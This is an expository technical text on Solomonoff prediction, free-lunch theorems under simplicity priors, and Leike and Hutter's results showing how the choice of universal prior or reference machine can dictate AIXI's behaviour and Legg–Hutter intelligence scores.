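1. If all the labels seen are 1, the algorithm guesses 1 for the remaining inputs. In all other cases it makes one constant guess, always 0 or always 1, whichever has the lower average error over those cases. The errors of the two constant guesses add up to 1, so the better one has an average error of at most one half.
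2. The labelling that gives every input a 1 has a very short program. Its weight therefore stays above some fixed amount δ however large n becomes, and the algorithm makes no errors on it.
3. Only 2^k − 1 other labellings agree with training labels that are all 1. A program for any of them must specify where the exceptions are, and their combined weight shrinks towards zero as n grows.
4. The average error is therefore at most (1 − δ)/2 plus an amount that shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below one half.

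If δ were 0.01, this would guarantee an average error just above 0.495. The whole gain comes from one labelling. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak", but it refutes the claim that all algorithms perform equally well under this prior.

Their second result is more useful. It concerns an algorithm that finds the simplest labelling consistent with the training data and uses it for everything else. If n now stands for the number of inputs, θ for the small fraction of them that come with labels, and K for the complexity of the true labelling, the algorithm's error is at most about

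2K / (nθ)

plus some constants. With a million inputs, 10,000 of them labelled, and a true labelling of 100 bits, the formula gives 2 per cent. Lattimore and Hutter put the constants at around 100 to 500 bits each for a natural reference machine, which raises the figure to somewhere between 4 and 12 per cent. A random labelling of a million inputs has a complexity of about a million bits, and for it the bound is useless.

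The guarantee also requires well-spread training data. Suppose the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits and the true label is the first bit. If the algorithm sees labels only for the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest consistent labelling is probably "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. If the labelled strings are chosen by coin toss, the algorithm will very likely find the true rule. Lattimore and Hutter add that the choice of universal machine can matter a lot with so few strings, but they expect its effect to disappear beyond about a thousand inputs if the machine is natural.

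### Search

In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter show that some search methods do better than others under a simplicity prior, provided the search space is large enough. The prior weights each function by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the function when given the search space and the possible values.

A simplicity prior can favor one search order over another because it gives more weight to functions with shorter descriptions. A lock with a million combinations can be treated as a function that is 1 at the combination that opens it and 0 everywhere else. The combination 000000 has a shorter description than 483917, so the lock it opens has more weight, and a thief should try 000000 first. These unequal weights violate Igel and Toussaint's condition for a tie between search algorithms. Everitt, Lattimore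 and Hutter's proof compares two functions of this kind, one with its 1 at the first point and one with its 1 at a point that has no short description.

The thief's advantage is small, however. Specifying a typical combination takes about 20 bits, so most of the locks have fairly similar weights, and a failed attempt gives no information about the combinations not yet tried. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter call functions like these locks needles in a haystack. If all million locks are equally likely, any method needs 500,000.5 attempts on average, or (|X| + 1)/2 for a search space of |X| points. The universal distribution gives each needle function at least c times the weight it has when all needles are equally likely, where c doesn't depend on the size of the space. The expected number of attempts is therefore at least c(|X| + 1)/2 for every search method, including uncomputable ones.

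A second argument covers other performance measures, but only for search methods that a program can carry out. For any such method, one can write a program that simulates it on every function and prints the function on which it does worst. This program is only slightly longer than the search method, however large the space is. The worst function therefore always has at least a fixed weight, so the method's expected loss is at least a fixed fraction of its worst possible loss.

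Together these results mean that a method can beat random search only by a constant factor as the search space grows, though that factor may be enormous. If the search method takes 100 bits to describe, the second argument gives a fraction of about 2^(−100), which amounts to less than one evaluation until the space has about 10³⁰ points. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter consider bounds this small mainly of theoretical interest. They attribute the limit to the many functions that are both simple and hard to optimise. In sequence prediction, by contrast, simplicity is enough for eventual success.

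### The invariance theorem

Both free-lunch results hold only for sufficiently large problems, and how large depends on the reference machine. The *invariance theorem* limits how much this choice can matter. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

The inequality holds because V is universal, so some interpreter program makes it behave exactly like U. Placing this interpreter before the shortest program that prints x on U gives a program that prints x on V. The compiler constant c is the length of the interpreter, so it is the same for every x. Exchanging U and V gives the reverse inequality, possibly with a different constant.

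The same argument applies to probabilities. If some coin flips make U print x, the same flips make V print x when the interpreter comes first, which happens with probability 2^(−c). V therefore assigns any string at least 2^(−c) times the probability that U assigns it. With a compiler constant of 100 bits, this factor is about 1 in 10³⁰, yet it adds at most 100 errors in prediction.

### How many errors a predictor can make

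*Solomonoff prediction* uses the coin-flip probabilities to predict a sequence one bit at a time. It is the universal mixture without actions. The predictor always guesses whichever next bit is more probable given the bits so far. If some program prints the sequence, then the number of wrong guesses over the whole infinite sequence is at most K, the length of the shortest such program:

1. Coin flips produce this program with probability 2^(−K), so the probability of the bits seen so far never falls below 2^(−K).
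2. When the guess is wrong, the bit that actually came had at most half of the probability.
3. Each wrong guess therefore cuts the probability of the bits seen so far by at least half. This probability starts at 1, and after K + 1 wrong guesses it would be below 2^(−K), which step 1 rules out.

Rathmanner and Hutter give a version for the probabilities themselves. If M(xₜ) is the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came at step t, then

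Σ (1 − M(xₜ)) ≤ K ln 2

where the sum runs over all steps and ln 2 is about 0.69. An infinite sum of non-negative numbers can stay finite only if the numbers approach zero, so the probability of the correct next bit approaches 1. Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for sequences with random elements. If a computable rule gives the true probabilities, the predictor's probabilities approach them with probability 1.

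Suppose now that a sequence has a 50-bit program on machine U, and that V needs a 100-bit interpreter to run U's programs. The sequence then has a program of at most 150 bits on V, so changing machines raises the maximum number of errors by at most 100. The guaranteed share of correct guesses depends on how many guesses there are:

| Number of guesses | Guaranteed correct on U (at most 50 errors) | Guaranteed correct on V (at most 150 errors) |
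|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 99.985% |

Over a million guesses the choice between these machines hardly matters.

### What the bound leaves open

The main weakness appears in the first row of the table, where the bound for V allows the predictor to be wrong about all of the first 100 bits. The compiler constant also has no upper limit, because any string has complexity 1 on some universal machine. A bad enough choice of machine can therefore make the error bound arbitrarily large, as Young notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026). Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any short sequence and any finite continuation, some universal machine leads the predictor to expect that continuation.

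A compiler constant of only ten bits allows two machines to make nearly opposite predictions about the next bit. One machine can give 0 a probability of 0.999 and the other 0.001, since these differ by a factor of 999, which is less than 2¹⁰. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the general point that invariance is far from showing that two machines lead to the same predictions.

The bound also gives no information about when the errors occur, as Lattimore and Hutter point out. A sequence may follow a simple pattern for a very long time and then change. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a bound on future errors that depends on how many bits it takes to describe the true rule to someone who already knows the sequence so far. Suppose a sequence repeats an image with a complexity of a million bits. The original bound allows around a million errors, but once the image has appeared, a very short program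 can copy it, and the new bound allows only a few more. If the future is nothing like the past, the new bound is almost as weak as the old one.

Rathmanner and Hutter suggest starting the sequence with everything already known, if necessary the whole of science, so that it is never short. This makes the predictions depend much less on the choice of machine. It can't rule out every bad machine, because for any finite body of knowledge, some machine has a larger compiler constant. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore also assume that the machine is natural, a term with no generally accepted definition.

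Another common reply is that predictors based on different machines eventually agree, because each approaches the true probabilities. But no program can compute Solomonoff's probabilities, so anyone who wants to use them needs a computable approximation, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that such approximations do not always converge. Someone who defends the choice of machine by appealing to eventual agreement therefore can't also answer the computability problem by appealing to approximations.

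### Does the bound justify Occam's razor?

Solomonoff prediction favours short programs and makes finitely many errors on every computable sequence. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, disputes the argument that this justifies Occam's razor by showing that favouring simple hypotheses is a reliable way to find the truth. He restates the method in Bayesian terms and concludes that its apparent preference for simplicity is really an assumption of *effectiveness*, roughly that the true hypothesis is one a program can compute.

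The guarantee of finitely many errors requires only that every computable sequence have positive weight. If a predictor uses a mixture in which the true sequence has weight w, the halving argument still works with w in place of 2^(−K), so the predictor makes at most log₂(1/w) errors. A weight of one in a thousand allows at most nine. Simple sequences need not have more weight than complex ones. A predictor whose universal prior gave 99.9 per cent of its weight to one extremely complex sequence would still make finitely many errors on every computable sequence.

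A prior that gives positive weight to infinitely many hypotheses must give most of them tiny weights, because the total can't exceed 1, so it favours some hypotheses over others. But it can favour any hypotheses, and calling the favoured ones simple doesn't explain why they deserve more weight. *Solomonoff induction* similarly concludes that these methods predict well because they dominate all the others in the class, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds to that explanation.

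Rathmanner and Hutter defend a preference for simplicity by deriving it from an equal weighting of programs instead of sequences. Suppose the world runs on some program of at most ℓ bits, and give every string of ℓ bits the same weight. A shorter program can be filled out to ℓ bits with arbitrary extra bits that don't affect what it does. If ℓ is 10, a three-bit program can be filled out in 2⁷ = 128 ways and an eight-bit program in only 4, out of 1,024 strings. The three-bit program therefore gets 32 times the weight, even though all the strings are weighted equally. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor.

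This shows that a preference for simplicity can follow from indifference. But the derivation requires a reason to be indifferent between programs rather than, as in Wolpert's theorem, between sequences. The most natural reason is that a program generated the sequence, which is close to the assumption Sterkenburg identifies. The derivation also relies on one particular machine, since the machine determines what each string of bits does.

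Rathmanner and Hutter's other defence appeals to experience. They argue that the world is full of structure, and that compression methods that look for repeated patterns work especially well on pictures of natural scenery. This is good evidence that simplicity priors have worked so far, but using it to argue that they will keep working is open to Hume's charge of circularity. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss that charge in connection with a similar assumption by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell.

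Sterkenburg's objection does not affect the error bound. If the sequence is computable, the predictor makes at most K errors, whether or not anyone can justify preferring simple hypotheses.

### Predicting and acting

The halving argument relies on the predictor seeing the next bit whatever it guessed, so each wrong guess is evidence against the programs that led to it. An agent gets no such correction, because it sees only the results of the actions it took. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter note a mild form of this problem in search, where the searcher must use each evaluation both to learn about the function and to look for its highest point. But a searcher can still return to any point it passed over.

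Suppose an agent can open a door or leave it closed. Leaving it closed gives a reward of 0.1 at every step. Opening it gives a reward of 1 at every later step in one environment and 0 in another. If the shortest program for each environment has 30 bits on machine U, the two environments have equal weight, so opening the door has an expected reward of 0.5 per step and the agent opens it. On machine V, which has a compiler constant of 10 bits, suppose the good environment takes 40 bits and the bad one still takes 30. The bad environment then has 1,024 times the weight of the good one, so the expected reward for opening the door drops to about 0.001 per step and the agent leaves it closed.

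The agent then receives a reward of 0.1 at every step, as it would in either environment, so the odds under Bayes's rule never move from 1,024 to 1. If the good environment is the true one, the agent gets a tenth of the reward it could have had. In prediction, ten more bits would have added at most ten errors. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses the same mechanism to make an agent follow any chosen computable policy.

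## How a bad universal prior dictates the agent's behaviour

An agent that leaves a door closed because it fears what lies behind it never finds out whether the fear was justified. In the earlier example, ten extra bits in the description of one environment had this effect, but only for that door. Leike and Hutter construct universal priors that govern everything the agent does. One gives all actions the same value throughout AIXI's lifetime. Another makes AIXI follow almost any policy the prior's designer chooses. Both priors give every environment in the class a positive weight, and AIXI remains Bayes-optimal. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes, this doesn't mean that AIXI earns the most reward in every environment.

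### The indifference prior

Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m steps. On an ordinary universal machine U, a program reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. Leike and Hutter build a new machine U′ that expects m extra bits at the start of every program and uses them to scramble the actions. Where the extra bit is 0, U′ passes the agent's action on unchanged. Where it is 1, U′ passes on the opposite action. In symbols,

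U′(sp, a) = U(p, a xor s)

where s is the string of extra bits, p is the rest of the program, a is the agent's series of actions, and "xor" flips an action wherever s has a 1. After step m the machine leaves the actions alone.

U′ is universal, because m zeros followed by p do exactly what p does on U. But when coin flips supply the program, every string of m extra bits is equally likely. If the lifetime is two steps and the agent takes action 0 and then action 1, the four possibilities are:

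| Extra bits | Actions that the program receives |
|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 1 |
| 01 | 0, 0 |
| 10 | 1, 1 |
| 11 | 1, 0 |

Any other pair of actions would produce the same four pairs in a different order. The probability of a series of percepts is an average over these pairs, so it doesn't depend on what the agent does, and neither does the expected reward. Every policy has the same expected reward as an agent that tosses a coin at each step under the ordinary mixture. This proves Leike and Hutter's Theorem 6, that for an agent with a finite lifetime there is a universal mixture under which all policies are optimal. AIXI's actions then depend entirely on how it breaks ties. If there are more than two actions, the same proof works with flipping replaced by addition that wraps around to 0 after the highest action.

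Learning doesn't help the agent, because each step has its own extra bit. Suppose action 1 always earns a reward on the ordinary machine and action 0 never does. An agent that takes action 1 and receives a reward can infer that the first extra bit was probably 0, but the second is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. A reward also gives no guidance about the next choice on Hibbard's machines that never return to a state. The prior can still favour simple patterns in the percepts, as long as they don't depend on the actions. With a one-step lifetime, the scrambling pairs Newcomb's predictor with an equally weighted environment that pays 1,000 dollars for one-boxing and 1,000,000 for two-boxing, so each act averages 500,500 dollars across the two.

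The construction must match the agent's lifetime, because after m steps the agent's actions reach the program unscrambled and the tie can break. Leike and Hutter also call U′ unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, even the program that prints zeros forever is more than 1,000 bits long. They compare this with the error bound for prediction, which is likewise uninformative until a sequence is longer than its shortest program.

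### The dogmatic prior

Theorem 7 doesn't need a finite lifetime. It starts from an ordinary universal mixture ξ, any computable policy π, and a small positive number ε. Leike and Hutter define a punishing environment ν in two parts:

- As long as all the agent's actions have been the ones that π would take, ν gives every percept the same probability as ξ.
- From the first action that π would not take, ν pays zero at every step for ever.

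This environment belongs to the class, because a program can work out what π would have done and can approach the probabilities of ξ from below. By the remixing lemma,

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

is therefore a universal mixture. The two weights add up to less than 1. As shares of their total, ν has 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has ε/(1 + ε).

The theorem concerns any history in which the agent has followed π so far and in which the value of π in ξ, counted from that point, is above ε. After such a history, the action that π takes is the only optimal action under ξ′:

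1. While the agent follows π, the two environments give every percept the same probability. Bayes's rule then multiplies both weights by the same number, so their shares never change.
2. Continuing with π has the same value in ν as in ξ, so it also has that value in ξ′, and the value is above ε.
3. Any other action has the value 0 in ν. Its value in ξ is at most 1, so its value in ξ′ is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is below ε.

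Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic because it makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology for fear of going to hell, where the reward is 0 forever. The policy π can be a poor one, as long as its value exceeds ε.

The proof depends on ν copying ξ exactly. In *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, an online discussion of the result, a commenter objected that in a simpler example, where hell pays a reward of ε for outputting 0, the agent would soon notice that its rewards were different and conclude that it wasn't in hell. The commenter suggested instead an agent that keeps printing "I am stupid" because it fears an environment that responds to that sentence as the ordinary prior predicts and to anything else with zeros. While the agent prints the sentence, nothing it sees is evidence against that environment.

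### A slot machine with two arms

In a *bandit problem*, an agent chooses between several slot-machine levers, or arms, with unknown payouts. Suppose there are two arms, the agent has always pulled the left one, and π is the policy of pulling it forever. Setting ε to 1/4 gives the punishing environment a share of 0.8 and the ordinary mixture 0.2. Under the ordinary mixture, the left arm has an expected payout of 0.3 per pull, and trying the right arm has a value of 0.9, including what the agent could earn afterwards.

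| | Value in the ordinary mixture (share 0.2) | Value in the punishing environment (share 0.8) | Value in the new mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pulling the left arm | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Try the right arm | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |

AIXI would try the right arm with the ordinary mixture, but with the new one it pulls the left arm again. If that pull yields a reward, Bayes's rule multiplies both shares by 0.3, leaving 0.24 and 0.06. If it doesn't, the rule multiplies both by 0.7, leaving 0.56 and 0.14. The odds stay at four to one, even after a million pulls, because the ordinary mixture's forecasts for the left arm change as results come in and the punishing environment's forecasts change in the same way.

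The agent does learn to predict the arm it pulls accurately. Leike proves that as a Bayesian agent follows a policy, its estimate of that policy's value approaches the true value with probability 1, provided the true environment is in its class. If the left arm pays 0.3 on average, the agent will come to value it at 0.3. But if the right arm pays 0.9 at every pull, the agent will still value it at about 0.18, because it never pulls that arm and so gets no evidence about it. It therefore earns a third of what it could.

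If the left arm stops paying, the agent's estimate for that arm falls, and once it has settled below 0.18 the agent tries the right arm. This one departure ends the dogma, because the punishing environment then pays zero whatever the agent does and no longer affects the comparison between actions. The agent then acts as AIXI would with the ordinary mixture. A single payment from the right arm reduces the weight of the punishing environment to zero. A commenter on *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* doubted that anyone could make the agent depart by withholding rewards if ε were small enough, since a stray reward (from a cosmic ray, say) might occasionally get through.

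Another participant asked whether the agent in such an example is being stupid, since it may really be too dangerous to find out. Given odds of four to one on permanent ruin, pulling the left arm is the right choice. The reply pointed out that the fault lies in the odds, because someone built the prior to make hell likely. The definition of a universal prior permits such odds, and the agent's experience cannot correct them.

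### From single actions to whole policies

The theorem applies only to computable policies, and it no longer constrains the agent once the policy's value in the ordinary mixture drops to ε or below. Leike and Hutter's Corollary 8 removes the second limitation for practical purposes. For any computable policy π and any ε greater than zero, there is a universal mixture that makes AIXI's value differ from π's by less than ε in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

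The proof uses discounting. With a geometric discount rate of 0.9, an agent that copies π for 44 steps gets a value within 0.01 of π's, because later steps have so little weight. Suppose the only percepts are a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. About 35 trillion histories of up to 44 steps are then consistent with π. After each of them, π has positive value in the ordinary mixture, because some environment with positive weight fits the history and gives reward from then on. Since there are finitely many histories, these values have a positive minimum. Leike and Hutter set the threshold for the dogmatic prior below that minimum, and the agent then follows π for all 44 steps, even if it receives no reward. Its value from the start is therefore within 0.01 of π's, whatever it does later.

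Corollary 9 shows that, for any policy and any finite lifetime, there is a universal mixture under which that policy's actions are the only optimal ones throughout the lifetime. The policy need not be computable, because a finite lifetime contains finitely many histories, and a program can look up the right action for each in a table. For example, AIXI's policy on another machine is not computable, but a table can hold its first thousand steps. Corollary 8 can be extended to incomputable policies in the same way, by first replacing the policy with a table of its early actions. Computability therefore matters only if the agent is to follow the policy indefinitely.

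With a finite lifetime, AIXI could still behave sensibly under the indifference prior if it had a sensible rule for breaking ties, but under the prior in Corollary 9 there are no ties to break. Young summarises the work as showing that any policy in any environment can be optimal on some universal machine. This is exact for agents with a finite lifetime. Over an unlimited future, the agent follows π only while π's value in the ordinary mixture remains above the threshold.

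### How far apart the machines are

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that one can choose the reference machine so that its simplicity prior is itself dogmatic, so nobody has to add the dogmatic part by hand. For ε = 1/4, such a machine could read two extra bits at the start of each program. If both are 0, it runs the rest of the program normally. Otherwise it runs the rest only as long as the agent's actions agree with π, and from the first disagreement it outputs zero rewards for ever. Two random bits are both 0 with probability 1/4, so the punishing versions get three quarters of the weight.

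Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the compiler constants between the ordinary machine U and their altered machines:

| | Extra bits to run the altered machine's programs on U | Extra bits to run U's programs on the altered machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U simulate itself, and the other complexities are also measured on U. For ε = 1/4, the formula gives two bits in the last column, which matches the machine just described. The weights in the 2015 proof would require three bits, because they give the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, or 1/8.

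With a compiler constant of two bits, someone who used the altered machine to predict sequences would raise the maximum number of errors by at most two. Someone who used it to act might never touch the right arm. Making the dogma much stricter costs only a few more bits:

| ε | Share of the punishing environment | Upper limit on the value of a departure | Extra bits to run U's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
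| 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1/10 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 4 |
| 1/100 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 7 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 10 |

Seven bits are enough to make AIXI follow any computable policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above one per cent of the maximum.

A program that simulates the altered machine on U has to contain π, so its length grows with the complexity of the policy. "Always pull the left arm" adds only a few bits, while a rulebook that takes a million bits to describe adds about a million. In both cases, U's own programs need only two extra bits on the altered machine. The indifference prior reverses this pattern. With a lifetime of 1,000 steps, U's programs need 1,000 extra bits on the altered machine, while simulating the altered machine on U adds only the bits needed to specify the number 1,000.

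Requiring a short compiler in only one direction would therefore allow one of the two constructions. Requiring it in both directions would exclude long scrambles and elaborate dogmas, but not simple dogmas such as always pulling the same arm.

Leike's thesis adds a third construction, in which the compiler constant for running U's programs is zero. It targets AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI that Hutter proposed. AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length for programs that provably never overstate the value of their own policy. At each step it runs these programs and takes the action of the one that outputs the highest value estimate.

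Leike's machine behaves exactly like U, except that it also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. If it found one, it would print a promised value of 2, which is more than any policy can earn. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this never happens. But Gödel showed in 1931 that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl cannot prove that the false promise will never appear. It therefore verifies no programs and has no action to take. The uncomputable AIXI behaves the same on both machines because their outputs are identical, so the weakness Leike exposes is in the proof search.

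### A version for other classes of environments

The 2015 proof puts the extra weight on one punishing environment built from the whole mixture. This works for AIXI because the class of lower semicomputable environments contains its own mixture. Many other classes do not contain theirs, such as a class of two bandits, which does not include their average.

A proof by Leike avoids this requirement by building a punishing copy of each environment. The copy behaves like the original while the agent follows π, and gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The proof then moves all but a fraction ε of each original's weight to its copy. This method works for any class of environments that contains the copies.

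Suppose the left arm pays 1 with probability 0.3 in environment A and with probability 0.6 in environment B, and the agent starts by considering A and B equally likely. With ε = 1/4 and the policy of always pulling the left arm, the weights are:

| Environment | Weight at the start | Weight after one payment from the left arm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| Punishing copy of A | 0.375 | 0.250 |
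| B | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Punishing copy of B | 0.375 | 0.500 |

The payment is evidence for B, which is now twice as likely as A. But each copy is still three times as likely as its original, so the copies together still have a weight of 0.75. The agent can therefore learn everything about the left arm without learning anything about whether pulling the right arm would ruin it. If the right arm had a value of 0.9 under the original weights, it has a value of 0.225 under the new ones. This is more than the 0.18 it has under the 2015 weights, but still less than the value of a left arm worth 0.3.

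### Which agents are susceptible

These proofs don't depend on AIXI's particular class of environments or on universal machines. Leike and Hutter conclude that any Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include environments that react to its actions is vulnerable to dogmatic priors, if the hypotheses can be reweighted freely. In his thesis, Leike narrows this to environments where the agent may be unable to recover from a mistake.

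The effect appears even in simple tasks. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm with a positive expected reward. In a *Markov decision process*, where the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action, it can keep AIXI in any loop that yields some reward. Leike and Hutter also consider sequence prediction with a reward of 1 for each correct bit. A policy π that gets only every third bit right earns a third of the maximum reward, so a dogmatic prior with a small enough ε keeps AIXI following π, even though random guessing would be right half the time.

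Even with a bad prior, AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it counts only the next reward. Leike and Hutter cite this result of Hutter's and remark that such an agent is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". With a simple pattern like this one, the agent learns to expect no reward when π is about to guess wrong. Guessing the other bit then risks nothing, and the first reward for doing so rules out the punishing environment. An agent that looks further ahead stays with π because it expects a third of the maximum reward on average from doing so.

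The other exception involves *ergodic* Markov decision processes, in which, roughly, the agent can always get from any state to any other. A Bayesian agent that considers only such processes cannot believe in hell, because a single departure never leads to zero reward forever. It can still believe in a long punishment, and with a discount rate of 0.9, a punishment of 200 steps would deter it about as well as an eternal one.

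The exception therefore also requires the *effective horizon*, the stretch of future that holds nearly all the remaining weight, to grow without limit. If step k has weight 1/k², for instance, an agent at step t has to look about 99t steps ahead to cover 99 per cent of the remaining weight. Any finite punishment eventually becomes small compared with this horizon. Leike and Hutter cite Hutter's proof that the value of the Bayes-optimal policy then approaches the best attainable.

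Leike stresses that this result requires the agent to mix over ergodic processes only, and that an ergodic true environment is not enough. A bandit is ergodic because both arms are always available, but AIXI with a dogmatic prior stays on the left arm because its class also contains environments that permanently punish leaving it. Only additional exploration, which AIXI's own calculation doesn't recommend, would distinguish the bandit from those environments.

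Changing the agent's decision theory doesn't remove the problem either. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world and use evidential decision theory. For any deterministic policy, such an agent can also hold dogmatic beliefs that make that policy its best response. A commenter on *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* expected the same of updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole policy in advance by its expected results under the prior.

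## Legg–Hutter intelligence and Pareto optimality as rankings

A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI repeating a poor action, yet AIXI remains optimal by the standard of that prior. To show that this behavior is bad, we need a way to rank policies that doesn't depend on the agent's own prior. The theory of universal agents offers two candidates, Legg–Hutter intelligence, which scores a policy by its average reward over a class of environments, and Pareto optimality, which compares policies one environment at a time. AIXI meets both standards, but so do many other policies, including some very bad ones.

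### The score and the case for it

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. In words: take the policy's value in each environment, multiply it by the environment's simplicity weight, and add up.

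Legg and Hutter made the class of environments as wide as they could while still allowing a computer, in principle, to run the test. They require that the total reward in each environment never exceed 1, rather than using a discount rate, because any fixed rate limits how far ahead an agent needs to look. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

The weights are unequal because no uniform weighting exists over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they regard Occam's razor as part of intelligence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, then 58 for k = 5, but 58 is the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

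Using Occam's razor doesn't always lead to the best outcome. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Answering "yes" wins the note and "no" loses it. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player is saying yes every time, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player might survive by luck. Legg and Hutter therefore want a measure that rewards the sensible choice on average, even if that choice sometimes fails.

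Legg and Hutter argue that the score puts simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that records which actions earned rewards scores higher than one that acts at random, and an agent that also plans two steps ahead scores higher still. A chess computer scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among many and the computer fails at everything else. If the shortest program for chess had 1,000 bits, a flawless player that earned nothing elsewhere would score 2^(−1,000). AIXI is defined to maximise this average, so it has the highest possible score.

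Legg and Hutter warned that a different reference machine can change how agents compare. With a compiler constant of ten bits, each weight can shrink by a factor of 1,024, so a score of 0.8 on one machine guarantees only about 0.0008 on another. They suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine. They expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and thought the order of their simple agents did not depend much on which natural machine was chosen, but they presented neither claim as a theorem.

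### How one environment can fix every score

Hibbard bases his case for restricting the machine on his Proposition 1. For any computable environment μ and any small positive number ε, there is a universal machine on which every agent's score lies between V/2 and V/2 + ε, where V is the agent's value in μ.

The proof builds the machine from an ordinary one:

1. The one-bit program "1" runs μ, so μ has the weight 1/2.
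2. A program that starts with between 1 and n zeros, followed by a 1, never halts. These programs use up almost all the remaining weight without describing any environment.
3. A program that starts with n + 1 zeros runs whatever follows on the ordinary machine. The new machine is therefore universal, but every environment other than μ needs at least n + 1 extra bits, and the weights of all of them together come to at most 2^(−(n + 1)).
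4. An agent's score is half its value in μ plus its weighted values elsewhere, which add at most 2^(−(n + 1)). Choosing n large enough brings this below ε.

Suppose μ is chess and n is 9, so chess has a weight of 0.5 and the other environments together have a weight of less than 0.001. A chess computer with a value of 0.9 at chess and 0 elsewhere scores 0.45. An agent with a value of 0.2 at chess and the maximum value in every other environment scores less than 0.101. If μ instead gives the same reward whatever the agent does, all agents' scores are within 0.001 of each other.

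The altered machine needs only ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Scores can therefore change completely between two machines that are close by the usual standard of compiler constants.

Even on an unaltered machine, finitely many environments determine all but ε of every score, because the weights are positive and have a finite sum. Hibbard points out that lucky early choices in a few simple environments can give one agent a lead that another cannot make up by doing well in difficult ones.

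In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) prove that, under weak technical conditions, any measure that averages an agent's performance over environments is equal, up to a constant factor, to its performance in some single environment. Choosing a universal measure of this kind therefore amounts to choosing one environment, though usually a very complicated one.

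### Matching the measure to the agent

Leike and Hutter use the same score with explicit discounting and the slightly larger class of lower semicomputable environments. A policy's score is then its value in the universal mixture:

Υ(π) = V(π, ξ)

No policy scores 0 or 1, because the mixture always includes heaven, an environment where every policy gets maximum reward, and hell, where every policy gets none. AIXI has the highest score if it uses the same mixture ξ as the measure. The policy that minimises expected reward has the lowest score. Leike and Hutter call it AIXI's twin sister, and it is just as hard to build.

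Three of their corollaries show what happens when the agent and the measure use different mixtures:

| | Held fixed | Chosen to fit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corollary 13 | The measure | The mixture that AIXI uses | AIXI scores within ε of the lowest score |
| Corollary 14 | AIXI | The measure | AIXI scores at most ε, while some other policies score at least 1 − ε |
| Corollary 15 | Any computable policy | The measure | The policy scores within ε of the highest score |

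The proof of Corollary 13 relies on Theorem 11, by which computable policies come arbitrarily close to the score of any policy. As in Corollary 9, a table of early actions can replace an uncomputable policy. With a discount rate of 0.9, a table of AIXI's actions for the first 44 steps scores within 0.01 of AIXI.

Computable policies come arbitrarily close to every score that some policy attains, but not to every number between the lowest and highest scores. For example, Leike and Hutter give 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment in which the first action leads either to heaven or to hell, so every policy scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001.

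The proof of Corollary 13 starts with a computable policy whose score is within ε/2 of the minimum. It then constructs a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI's value differ from that policy's by less than ε/2 in every environment, including the mixture that defines the intelligence measure. AIXI with this prior therefore scores within ε of the minimum.

Corollary 14 needs only the first action. Suppose AIXI starts by going left. Let ν be the environment that sends agents who start by going left to hell and all others to heaven, and let the new measure use the mixture

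ξ′ = (1 − ε)ν + εξ

which is universal by the remixing lemma. If ε is 0.01, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while a policy that always goes right scores at least 0.99. The proof uses no property of AIXI except that it goes left first, so it works equally well against any deterministic policy. Hibbard had made a similar point in 2008 with an environment that held a table of AIXI's possible behaviour over its first n steps and paid AIXI nothing during them.

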